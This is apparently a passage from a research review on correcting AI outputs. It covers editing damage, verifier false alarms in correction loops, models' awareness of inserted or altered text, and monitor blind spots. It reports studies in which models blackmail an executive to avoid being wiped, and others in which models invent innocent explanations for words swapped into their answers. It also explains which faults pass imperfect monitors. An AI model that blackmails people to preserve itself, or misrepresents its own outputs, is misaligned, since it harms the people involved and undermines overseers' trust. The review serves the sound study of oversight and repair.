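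Laban and colleagues also separated missing content from altered content. They compared the number of items in the original, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe, with the number left after editing. If c is the share of items still present and s is the overall score, then

total loss = (1 − c) + (c − s)

where 1 − c is deletion and c − s is corruption. Suppose a recipe with 20 items comes back with 18 and scores 0.7. Deletion accounts for 0.1 of the loss and corruption for 0.2.

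Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss in the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The stronger models lose less overall, but a larger share of their loss is hard to spot, because a changed quantity looks like any other, whereas a user may notice that a list has become shorter.

Tools that let a model edit part of a file did not prevent this in a test by Laban and colleagues. Four GPT models given tools for reading files, writing files and running code all did worse than without them, by about six points on average. The models often wrote out whole files anyway, and using the tools gave them more text to process. The set-up was basic, so a purpose-built editor might do better. GPT-5.4 also did worse on longer documents. After 20 edits, it preserved 91.4% of documents with about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% of those with about 10,000.

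These rates are probably much higher than they would be for correcting one phrase. The tasks restructure whole documents, and splitting or sorting a document is harder for a model than making a local change. A low score also doesn't show whether the error came from the edit or from the attempt to undo it. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and says that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. Models have also improved quickly, with GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 only 16 months apart.

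A repair system can prevent most collateral changes by having ordinary software insert the new words and copy everything else exactly. But this also preserves any sentences that relied on the error. If the model can edit more of the text, it can fix those sentences, but it may also change correct ones. The best region to open for editing is the flagged span plus whatever depends on it, so the system has to find those dependencies.

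### Tracking what depends on what

Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a system that does this for long documents. It divides a document into units such as sections, paragraphs, figures and tables, and connects them with four kinds of link:

- An explicit reference, as when a paragraph cites "Figure 2".
- An implicit dependency, as when a paragraph uses a term that another one defines. To find these, a language model judges whether removing one unit would make the other incomplete or ambiguous.
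- Containment, as when a section contains a paragraph.
- A topical relation, when the two units have similar meanings.

When a user requests an edit, the system finds the target and follows its links to the units of text it relies on and those that rely on it. The system gives the model up to about 1,500 tokens of these units, prioritizing references, then implicit dependencies, then topical relations. After the edit, it checks for broken references, changed terms that other units use, and related passages whose meanings have diverged. It then updates the links.

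Across six models, LEDGER raised average consistency from 56.6% to 76.5%. The share of edits that met all the criteria rose from 41% to 78%. In the baseline, a model read the entire document but changed only the targeted section, so the test doesn't show how LEDGER would compare with a model that was free to revise everything.

Three parts of the system contributed to the gain in consistency. Without dependency tracking, the system relied only on similarity of meaning, and consistency fell from 76.2% to 62.5%. It fell to 68.3% when the model received the full document instead of the selected units, and to 71.1% without the checks after the edit. More context didn't help once the important dependencies were included. On documents of 10,000 tokens, doubling the context limit from 1,500 to 3,000 tokens made almost no difference.

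LEDGER reached 86% consistency on edits to text that other passages cite, but only 54% when it had to move or renumber sections. It also depends on a language model to find the implicit links, so it can overlook an outdated sentence if the model misses a link.

The consistency score comes from fixed rules that check references, terminology and section numbering. None of these rules would reliably catch "a few hundred items" in a paper about 80 documents. The results are therefore good evidence that tracking dependencies preserves a document's structure, but weaker evidence that it keeps the facts correct. Testing LEDGER on Kruthof's papers would be a natural next step.

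### When the flagged text was right

So far, the flagged fact has been wrong and the new one right. Monitors make mistakes, though, and a repair system acts on those too. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) gives an exact formula for the result. Let e be the share of claims that are wrong at the start. The monitor flags a share d of the wrong claims, and the repair fixes a share r of those. It also flags a share f of the correct claims, and the repair breaks a share b of those. Afterwards, the share of wrong claims is

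e(1 − d × r) + (1 − e) × f × b

The repair reduces errors only if it fixes more wrong claims than it breaks correct ones, which means e × d × r must be greater than (1 − e) × f × b. When most claims are correct, even a small f can produce many false alarms. Suppose 5% of claims are wrong (e), and the monitor flags 80% of the wrong claims (d) and 10% of the correct ones (f). Out of 1,000 claims, it flags 40 wrong ones and 95 correct ones. If the repair fixes three quarters of the flagged wrong claims (r) and breaks one in five of the flagged correct ones (b), it removes 30 errors and adds 19.

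*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tested repairs to answers that a model had based on supplied documents. A detector flagged 916 answers as containing something the documents did not support. The researchers split these answers into 7,926 claims, and a verifier (another language model) estimated whether the documents supported each one. The researchers then compared three ways of handling the 3,014 claims that scored below 0.5.

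One example is the claim that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supports the possible 15-year sentence but not the date. Deleting the claim removes the supported part too. Substituting text from the source gives "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and rewriting gives "She could face 15 years in prison". If a rewrite failed a final check, the system tried a substitution. If a substitution failed, the system deleted the claim.

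Three language models then judged whether each repaired answer still contained anything unsupported:

| Repair | Text kept | Judged faulty by Qwen | By Llama | By Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 64.3% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Substitute | about 75% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 80.1% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, from deletion, which removed the most unsupported content, to rewriting, which removed the least. Their estimates of the size of the effect differ widely. The improvement was largest in Qwen's scores, but Qwen also served as the verifier, so some of that improvement may reflect consistency with its own earlier decisions.

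Keeping more text doesn't necessarily make an answer better. One answer described a restaurant's ambiance as "classy and casual", and the system replaced that description with a sentence from the source that called the menu "too scattered and overwhelming". The measure counts this as kept text, although the information about the ambiance is gone. Nobody tested which repaired answers readers would prefer.

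The verifier caught most of the unsupported claims, but most of its flags were false alarms. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of the claims to human annotations. The verifier flagged 1,035 of the 1,206 claims that the annotators had marked as unsupported (86%) and 1,549 of the other 5,715 (27%). Because supported claims were nearly five times as common as unsupported ones, only 40% of its flags were correct.

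By the formula above, rewriting would still reduce the number of errors unless it introduced errors into many of the supported claims. If it fixed all 1,035 real errors, the total would fall unless it introduced errors into about two thirds of the 1,549 falsely flagged claims. Deletion would do more harm, because it would remove about three supported claims for every two unsupported ones.

Human annotators had marked 176 of the 916 answers as error-free, but the system also edited 83.5% of these. When it edited them by deletion, it removed an average of 2.69 claims from each.

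These edits might not all have been mistakes. Before any repair, Qwen judged 74.4% of the 176 clean answers to be faulty, Llama 78.4% and Gemma 97.7%. The annotators may have missed some errors, or the judges may have been too strict. The detector had also flagged these answers out of 1,757 clean ones, so they may include more borderline cases than usual. Gemma's verdict is weak evidence, since it found fault with nearly every answer in every condition. Only another round of human checking could show how many of the edits did harm.

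### How a correction loop makes true claims false

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) includes that kind of checking. The researchers had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, split each answer into claims and compared them with passages from the guidelines. If the smaller model refuted a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer and the check ran again, up to three times. The researchers ran each question three times with each of four ways of searching the guidelines, for 1,920 runs in total.

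Depending on the search method, between 85.2% and 95.1% of the loops converged, meaning that the verifier no longer refuted any claim. A loop can converge because the model fixed an error, because it made the claim too vague to refute, or because the verifier missed an error.

The researchers audited all 606 claims that the verifier refuted on its first pass. Only 284 were real errors. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, and the verifier had simply been wrong. The rest were correct according to another source or matched a different version of the guidelines. After grouping repeated claims, the researchers traced what happened to each one:

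| Result of the loop | Real errors (59) | Correct claims refuted by mistake (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Ended up correct | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Became wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted when the loop ended | 6 | 8 |
| Differed between runs | 2 | 5 |

The 15 correct claims that became wrong were rewritten only because the verifier mistakenly refuted them. No accurate version of a claim will satisfy a mistaken refutation, so the rewriting model can change the fact, soften it until the verifier accepts it, or keep the claim and fail the next check.

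Weakening a claim can remove information a doctor needs. Rewriting also weakened 11 of 18 claims that were correct according to another source but had no direct support in these guidelines. A rewrite might, for example, change "is recommended" to "may be considered". In a medical guideline, those phrases can stand for different grades of advice, so the softer version could be wrong.

The verifier still refuted 76 claims in the final answers. Of these, 27 were correct and 49 were real errors. The loop had introduced 17 of the 49 errors (35%).

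Even so, the loop did much more good than harm. Only 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%, contained one of these 49 errors. That figure leaves out errors the verifier accepted. To estimate how common those were, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers put the error rate among accepted claims at 3.2%, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%. One accepted claim gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline says 170. The share of final answers with at least one error is therefore probably well above 1.7%.

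More rounds of correction may not settle these disputes. *VERGE* (2026) describes a similar system that extracts cancer symptoms from medical notes. Of the 367 claims it sent for correction, 61.6% kept their original label and 21.8% changed. Another 16.1% switched back and forth between labels until the system reached its five-round limit and passed them to a human.

A second opinion is probably more useful. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check a sample of the verifier's decisions. It disagreed with 45.5% of the flags that had led to harmful corrections. It also disputed 11 claims that the verifier had accepted, and the doctor found three of those wrong, compared with two of 89 from the rest of the sample. However, GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may miss some of its own errors.

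A system can also decide whether an edit is worth the risk. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) describes a method for financial questions that uses trial data to estimate how often each type of edit fixes a wrong answer or damages a right one. Suppose a draft has a 20% chance of being wrong, and an edit would fix 30% of wrong drafts but damage 10% of right ones. The expected gain is 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.02, so the system keeps the draft. When it does edit, it changes only the suspected problem, by adding text for a missing fact or replacing the words concerned for a wrong figure.

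### What a repair test has to measure

A test that looks only at the flagged span misses all of these failures. Suppose the answer about the hall also says that parking is free, which is true. The monitor flags the capacity, and three systems repair the answer:

| Repaired answer | Capacity right | Conclusions updated | Parking still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| It holds 180. All 210 guests will fit. You do not need a second room. Parking is free. | Yes | 0 of 2 | Yes |
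| It holds 180. Your 210 guests will not fit. You need a second room. There is no parking. | Yes | 2 of 2 | No |
| It holds 180. Your 210 guests will not fit. You need a second room. Parking is free. | Yes | 2 of 2 | Yes |

A test that checks only the flagged number would give all three full marks. To tell them apart, the test needs a list of which sentences should change and which should not, as in Kruthof's benchmark.

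The test also needs cases in which the monitor is wrong. If the original answer correctly gives the capacity as 180 and the monitor flags it, the system should leave it unchanged. A test with only real errors can't show how often the system changes a correct answer. The share of false flags should be close to what the monitor produces in use, because the balance between errors fixed and errors added depends on it.

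The test should also measure how much correct, useful information remains. Otherwise a system could score well by deleting most of the answer or making its claims too vague to be wrong. A person or model other than the verifier has to do the scoring, and should also check a sample of the claims the verifier accepted. In the cardiology study, checking such a sample revealed that errors remained in text the loop had passed.

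## How does a model continue after its words have been changed?

If the system edits an answer while the model is still writing, the model continues from the new wording. If it edits a finished answer, the new wording goes into the conversation history, which the model processes again before each later reply. Either way, the edited text takes the place of the model's own words, and normally nothing marks which parts came from elsewhere.

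Suppose the system has changed the hall's capacity from 240 to 180, and the party planner then asks the model where it found that figure. The model, which never wrote 180, might make up a source, go back to 240, or reply that somebody changed its answer. Researchers have studied reactions like these by altering models' words, mostly to find out whether a model can detect tampering.

### Swapping a word as the model writes

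The crudest of these tests is the *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026). Whenever a model writes "the", the software replaces it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", before the model produces the next token. Cetoli tested 19 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 100 easy factual questions once with each of 101 substitutes, for 10,100 trials per model. The substitutes were the names of 100 everyday objects and the phrase "Mandela effect", a term for false memories that many people share.

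Three other language models judged each reply by majority vote. They could give a reply several labels, so the percentages overlap. Cetoli left out replies that never used "the", which made up at most 15% of any model's trials.

| What the judges found | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The reply derailed: it became incoherent or repetitive, or fixated on the odd word | 62% | 97% |
| It still gave the right answer | 12% | 48% |
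| It remarked that a word was out of place | 1% | 46% |
| It stated that a word had been substituted | 0% | 1.3% |

Across all the models, fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that a word had been substituted. When models commented on the word, they usually gave an innocent explanation. One model, which had "rowboat" inserted into its answer about the days of the week, apologised and claimed it had meant to write "That's all!" Another attributed the word to a typing error by the user. A third claimed it had added the word to be playful.

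Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is high when a token was unlikely given the text before it. For a token with probability p, the surprisal is

−ln p

in units called nats. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 4.61. Cetoli averaged this over the eight tokens after each swap, leaving out the swapped word itself, and subtracted the average for an undisturbed answer to the same question. The difference was positive for all 19 models, ranging from 0.06 to 0.54 nats. At 0.54, the model was giving the tokens it chose about 42% less probability than usual.

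The swap raised every model's surprisal, but this doesn't mean that the models had identified the cause, since a strange word would probably raise surprisal whoever had written it. The size of the rise was also a poor predictor of whether a model would comment on the word. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise and remarked on the word in 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B had a rise of only 0.18 nats and remarked on it in 46%.

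The derailment rates are poor evidence about ordinary repairs. A noun in place of "the" breaks the grammar and is unrelated to the subject, whereas a repair tool normally inserts a relevant phrase that fits the sentence. The benchmark also repeats the swap every time the model writes "the", even when the model is trying to explain or fix the problem. One model, asked about leap years, ended up writing "Lantern is replaced with lantern, which is not a word." A repair tool would change the passage once and then let the model continue.

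Accurate explanations are probably scarce after real repairs too, since a model that can't identify such an obvious substitution is unlikely to identify a subtle one. However, Cetoli tested only models that fit on a single 48 GB graphics processor, so the results don't cover the strongest current systems.

### One change in a chain of reasoning

Models cope much better with a single change, at least in their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on problems that all nine could solve. They interrupted each model's reasoning at one of five points, altered it, and had the model continue eight times. The alterations included random characters, an unrelated Wikipedia passage, a wrong step and an invented mathematical fact. In most cases, the majority of the eight continuations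 still reached the right answer. Larger models recovered more often, and early changes did more damage than late ones.

Recovering from irrelevant or misleading text made the reasoning more than 200% longer in some settings, because the models stopped to check what had gone wrong. When the working was paraphrased, its meaning stayed the same, but the models then reasoned for less time and made more mistakes. Von Recum and colleagues link this to the loss of short expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", which often come just before a model corrects itself.

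The comparison is slightly unfair to paraphrasing, which rewrote all the working up to the cut, while the other changes affected only the last step. It still suggests that a repair tool should not polish text it has no reason to change. If the model had written "240, but check this with the venue", a smoother version without the caveat could make the model less likely to check the number later.

### Models seldom mention a change unless asked

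Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, define prefill awareness as a model's ability to tell its own earlier output from text that someone inserted or edited. In one experiment, they replaced one of the assistant's turns in each of 198 conversations, usually with text by a different model, and asked 14 models only to continue. Each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations.

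Some of the same models did much better when asked directly. Wang and colleagues had them rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that a turn had come from another source. Given one replaced turn and one original, Claude Opus 4.6 would rate the replaced turn higher about 80% of the time. Three older OpenAI models did worse than guessing.

What a model says when asked about tampering can differ sharply from what it does when it continues the conversation. In one example, researchers inserted a passage about a software tool called LangChain into a conversation about coping with a Holocaust denier. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 about that turn, it put the probability of tampering at 100%. When they asked it to continue the conversation, it ignored the passage and returned to the original subject.

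Altered reasoning is harder for models to detect, even when asked directly. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four large open models on science, general knowledge and maths problems. They altered half of the chains of reasoning, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without a warning, the models did no better than guessing and did not mention the changes. When warned that someone might have edited their reasoning, they did slightly better, but often not by a statistically significant margin. This was true even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's.

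The models were also about as good at spotting changes in another model's reasoning as in their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were recognising oddities in the text and had no special familiarity with their own way of reasoning. The easiest change to detect was an inserted sentence about the Amazon rainforest. Accuracy fell below chance when the inserted sentence was on topic but didn't follow from the rest. A competent repair would be more like the on-topic sentence than the rainforest one.

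### Reacting without recognising

A model can react to inserted text without identifying it as foreign. In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues used harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option and recorded whether the model's final answer moved away from that text, which they call resistance. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had written all of the earlier text itself.

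Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned its own text. The table shows how often it did only one of the two.

| Where the researchers inserted the text | Detected it but went along with it | Resisted it without detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| At the start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| In an earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

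Style mattered most for detection. When another model reworded the inserted text, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose almost fivefold, but resistance hardly changed. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text went against the model's usual preference, so much of it may be the model returning to its normal answer. A repair tool that has a second model write the new passage could therefore leave a stylistic clue, although a corrected number would not. If the model strongly tends to write 240, it may return to that figure without identifying 180 as an edit. The experiment covered only preferences, so it doesn't show how often this would happen with facts.

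Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of recognition in a model's predictions. They used entropy, which is the average surprisal the model expects from its next token:

H = −∑ p ln p

with the sum running over every possible next token. Entropy is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to a few tokens. Across several families of models, it was three to four times lower when a model was continuing its own text than when it was processing text from elsewhere. In one test, five models each processed answers written by all five, and every model had its lowest entropy on its own. The effect was missing in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size.

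An inserted opening can leave a model less certain for the rest of an answer. When a user writes "Think of a food", the model has often settled on one before it writes anything. Asvin G. and Lindsey started the answer with "Haggis is" and found that entropy over roughly the next 300 tokens was higher than when the user had asked about haggis in the first place. The same happened with all eight subjects they tried, including sports, philosophers and inventions.

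The large Llama model in this study could also report that someone else had written its opening, but it seems to work this out only when asked. The researchers replaced the stored results for the user's request with those from a request that named the food. The model's probability of reporting an inserted opening then fell from 56–99% to below 1% in four of five subjects, and to 16% in the fifth. The swap worked even when made after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. Changing only the internal signals tied to surprise and entropy did not affect the verdict.

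This could explain why Cetoli's swaps raised surprisal in every model, yet almost no model reported a substitution. The rise in surprisal is automatic, but a model may not make the comparison needed to report a substitution unless someone asks. The evidence for the separate mechanism comes from one model and short, simple prompts.

### Why a "yes" is weak evidence

Asking a model whether its text has changed creates another problem, because some models tend to say yes. If a model says yes to 60% of edited answers and also to 60% of untouched ones, it has detected nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, which is

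(share of edited texts flagged + share of untouched texts passed) / 2

Opus 4.5 detected 35% of the insertions in its reasoning and raised no false alarms, for a score of about 68%. Guessing or always answering yes would score 50%.

Even that comparison can mislead if the alteration itself makes the model more likely to answer "yes". In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) altered a small Llama model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and asked whether it had detected an injected thought. After they corrected for its usual bias towards "no", its accuracy reached 97.3%. But the same alterations also pushed it towards "yes" on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 settings, the shifts towards "yes" on these questions and on the detection question had a correlation of 0.999.

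Other models show less of this bias. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that similar alterations did not make Claude Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a Qwen model said yes to some absurd questions, but far less often than it detected real injections (30% to 60% of the time). All three studies changed activations, not text, so they give a reason to include control questions in tests of edited text but don't prove that models can't detect edits.

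A bias of this kind appears with text. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 about its turns in programming tasks, it denied writing almost all of them, including most of the successful ones it had written itself. Some other models were more likely to claim a turn as their own if the task had succeeded. Irrelevant clues also affected models' answers. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in the messages, and removing them substantially changed how often Opus 4.5 denied writing the text. An editing tool that leaves stray markup could have a similar effect.

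A general tendency to say yes doesn't help a model choose between passages, so asking where the change is avoids that problem. Hahami and colleagues found that their small model could identify which of ten sentences had altered activations up to 88% of the time. Napa and colleagues edited text instead, and told their models that someone had changed one step and what kind of change it was. On general knowledge questions, the models located a paraphrased or deleted step only a few percent of the time. They located an irrelevant inserted sentence in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases.

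### When the deleted text was the latest version

Failing to notice a deletion matters most when the deleted passage had updated something earlier in the conversation. Suppose a user asks for a hotel within a price limit and later lowers the limit to $50. If a system deletes the second message, the old limit stays in the conversation and nothing marks it as out of date.

Park, Yoon and Lim (2026) tested this in *TPBench* while studying software that shortens long conversations. They used two collections of booking dialogues, SGD and MultiWOZ, in which people had labelled every change to a detail such as a price or a departure time. A small Llama model processed each dialogue and gave the current value of one detail. The researchers then deleted the turn in which the user had changed that detail. As a control, they deleted an irrelevant turn of similar length by the same speaker.

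| Deleted text | SGD: correct | SGD: old value | MultiWOZ: correct | MultiWOZ: old value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 9.4% | 80.1% | 6.2% |
| The turn with the change | 50.8% | 23.4% | 39.1% | 28.6% |
| One irrelevant turn | 67.2% | 9.4% | 80.1% | 6.2% |
| The turn with the change and every turn stating the new value | 7.0% | 44.5% | 1.9% | 48.4% |
| The same number of irrelevant turns | 64.8% | 10.2% | 81.1% | 4.4% |

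In every condition, the model declined to answer in at most 1.3% of cases. When all the evidence for the new value was gone, it gave the old value almost half the time, and most of its other answers were also wrong. The old value was often a reasonable answer given what was left in the conversation, but the user would wrongly take it as current.

Repetition gave some protection. In 102 of the 128 SGD dialogues, the booking system had also stated the new value, often to confirm it, which helps explain why half the answers were still correct after the first deletion. If a monitor removes every mention of a hall's corrected capacity but leaves an earlier, wrong figure, that protection is gone and the model may well go back to the wrong figure. Park and colleagues tested only one small model, and a stronger one might question the gap more often, though the remaining text may not show that anything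 is missing.

### Telling the model or editing silently

A system can make its edit silently or tell the model about it. Silent editing is simpler and avoids the risk that the model will overreact to a warning. These experiments suggest that it usually works for a small, fluent correction, since the model is unlikely to mention the change and one altered step rarely disrupts its reasoning.

The main drawback is that the model has no accurate record of what happened. If the planner asks why the capacity changed, the model may apologise for a mistake it never made or blame the user, as Cetoli's models did. Silent editing could also become less reliable as models improve. Napa and colleagues could not test the leading commercial models, which they expect to be better at detecting changes, and they warn that a model may behave differently if it suspects tampering.

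A general warning about inserted text can make repair less effective. Wang and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 in advance that someone might have inserted text into its side of the conversation, and that it should not let such text steer it. Detection rose by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. This helps against an attacker, but a model should accept text inserted by a repair system. A model that resists the correction to the hall's capacity would go back to 240. The warning also made the model more likely to move away from its own earlier turn when nobody had tampered with it, in 12% of cases, up from 1%.

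Vague hints didn't help in Cetoli's benchmark either. The phrase "Mandela effect" could have hinted that something was wrong with the model's memory of the text. It raised the share of replies that remarked on the odd word from 16% to 22%, but also raised derailment from 78% to 89%.

A specific notice looks more promising, such as one stating that the system changed the capacity from 240 to 180 to match the venue's records. The model would not have to find the edit itself, which Napa's models could rarely do. It would also have a reason to keep the new figure and could answer truthfully if the planner asked about it. The closest evidence comes from SecReason's security warnings, which worked much better when they suggested a fix, but those warnings left the faulty code in view. None of these experiments compares a silent correction with an announced one in an ordinary answer.

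The model probably doesn't need a notice about small corrections if nobody is likely to ask about the change. There is more reason to include one after a deletion, because the model can't infer that an older value is out of date if the update has disappeared. The notice doesn't have to repeat what the system removed. If the deleted message contained a private address, for example, the notice could include only the fact that the user has since moved and the earlier address is out of date.

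## Can a model restore or work around what was removed?

Removed content can return in three ways. The model may write the same idea again, because whatever led to it is still in the context. The monitor may miss some faults, and those are the ones that remain in the answers that pass. If a developer trains a model on answers that a monitor has edited, the training can reward answers that avoid triggering edits. None of this requires the model to intend anything or to detect that someone has changed its text.

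### Ideas that come back

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measured how hard it is to keep an idea out of a model's reasoning. In its fictional scenario, a model works as a company's email assistant. The emails show that an executive plans to wipe the model at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to reveal the affair. The researchers collected 20 chains of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four open models, then resampled from each sentence 100 times to see what the model would have written instead.

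A single resample can mislead, because a model often drops a sentence and then makes the same point a few lines later. The researchers therefore gave each sentence a resilience score:

1. Cut the chain just before the target sentence and have the model continue from there.
2. Search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the target.
3. If the match is close enough, cut the chain at that point and have the model continue again.
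4. Stop when the new text contains no close match, or after a fixed number of rounds. The score is the number of rounds the idea survived.

Statements about the model's own survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove. They disappeared after about one to four rounds in all four models. Plans, such as a sentence proposing a threatening email, were more persistent.

Plans also influenced the model's final action more than survival statements did. Macar and colleagues compared the original outcomes with those from continuations in which the removed idea never reappeared. Outcomes were almost the same without the survival statements (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, where zero means no difference), but differed more without the plans. When the researchers replaced each sentence only once and ignored later repeats, all types of sentence looked about equally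 important.

The result for plans follows partly from how the measure works, since a reasoning chain that never again mentions a threatening email is unlikely to end with one. The result for survival statements is more informative. It suggests that these sentences accompany the decision to blackmail but do little to cause it, although the researchers stress that a test of the text alone can't settle what drives a model internally. The scores also depend on software that compares the meanings of sentences, so a sentence that returns as a loose paraphrase could be counted as removed.

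A repair tool should keep checking the output after the edit. Suppose a removed idea has a 2% chance of returning in each later sentence, independently of the others. Over 50 sentences, the chance that it returns at least once is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A tool that checks only the replacement would usually miss it. This persistence may also help explain why plain resampling, with up to five retries, removed less than a fifth of the harmful answers in the CARE safety tests.

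### Inserted sentences and resampled ones

Besides removing an idea, a system can try to steer the model away from it by adding a sentence. Macar and colleagues compared two ways of doing this, using sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. For the off-policy method, they wrote the sentences by hand or took them from another model's reasoning or from a different chain by the same model. For the on-policy method, they resampled at the chosen point until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning.

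The off-policy sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. The on-policy ones had much larger effects, and for some types of sentence they eliminated the behaviour. The researchers also examined the text just after each insertion. The figures below are the share of cases in which the model simply carried on as before:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths problems |
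|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Same model, different chain | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail scenario, even the off-policy sentences changed the model's immediate plan in more than 60% of cases. The final decision hardly changed, so the model must often have returned to its original plan. A monitor that checked only the next sentence or two would have marked many of these edits as successful.

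In maths, the pattern was reversed, with the model ignoring resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. A mathematical correction probably depends less on the surrounding reasoning than a change of strategy does, which should help tools that insert facts. Correcting a hall's capacity is more like correcting maths than raising an ethical doubt, but nobody has tested that case.

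Resampling can only produce sentences that the model has some chance of writing, so the system has to get any fact the model lacks from an outside source.

### Removing a source without removing its influence

An idea can also persist after the text that prompted it is removed. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a misleading hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 questions where the hint raised the chance of the wrong answer by at least ten percentage points. For each, they picked a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

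They then deleted the hint from the question, kept the first sentence of the reasoning, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end of the chain. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, even though the hint was gone. This rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible.

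The hint seems to have worked through many small choices about which facts to recall and when to double-check. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present. A monitor looking for false statements might find nothing to flag in reasoning like this. However, the 40 questions include only cases where the hint worked, and most hints of this kind don't change a model's answer.

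The same paper describes a similar pattern in hiring decisions. When the researchers changed only the name on a CV, to suggest a Black woman or a white man, a small Qwen model's reasoning almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender. Even so, differences in which sentences appeared in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, on average. Deleting every mention of ethnicity would therefore have had little effect.

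A party planner might upload an old brochure that gives a hall's capacity as 240. The model doesn't quote the figure in its reasoning, but it skips a check it would otherwise have made. If the system later deletes the brochure and keeps the reasoning, the model may still conclude that all 210 guests will fit. The reliable fix is to rewind to the point before the model read the brochure and discard everything after it.

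Redundancy in a chain of reasoning makes it more likely that a model can work around a deletion. *Thought Branches* deals with deleted ideas that reappear in words, but a conclusion can survive even if the deleted step never reappears. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes experiments that deleted or altered one step at a time and left the rest of the chain intact. The models could still reach the right answer from the other steps, even when the missing one was important. This redundancy is useful when the answer is right, but it works against a monitor that deletes a dangerous or false step, because the remaining steps can still lead to the same conclusion.

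### What passes an imperfect monitor

Even if no idea ever came back, a monitor would still change the mix of faults in the answers it lets through. Let b be the share of outputs that are bad, r the share of bad outputs that the monitor detects, and f the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake. Of all outputs, b(1 − r) are bad and pass, and (1 − b)(1 − f) are good and pass. The share of bad outputs among those that pass is therefore

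b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

With b = 0.1, r = 0.9 and f = 0.02, 10,000 outputs divide as follows:

| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 180 | 1,080 |
| Passed | 100 | 8,820 | 8,920 |

The bad share falls from 10% to about 1.1%, but all 100 of the remaining bad outputs are of a kind the monitor misses. If it detects every crude insult and no polite libel, for example, libel might rise from a tenth of the bad outputs to all of them. Running the same monitor again won't find these outputs, and a reader who trusts the filter may be less alert to them.

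The number of bad answers users receive also depends on what the system does with flagged outputs. If the system blocks them, 100 of the 10,000 users receive a bad answer and 1,080 receive none. If it redraws each one until something passes, everyone gets an answer, but about 112 of the answers are bad. Some oversight protocols for AI agents also redraw actions that a monitor flags as suspicious, so they too let through more bad actions than blocking would.

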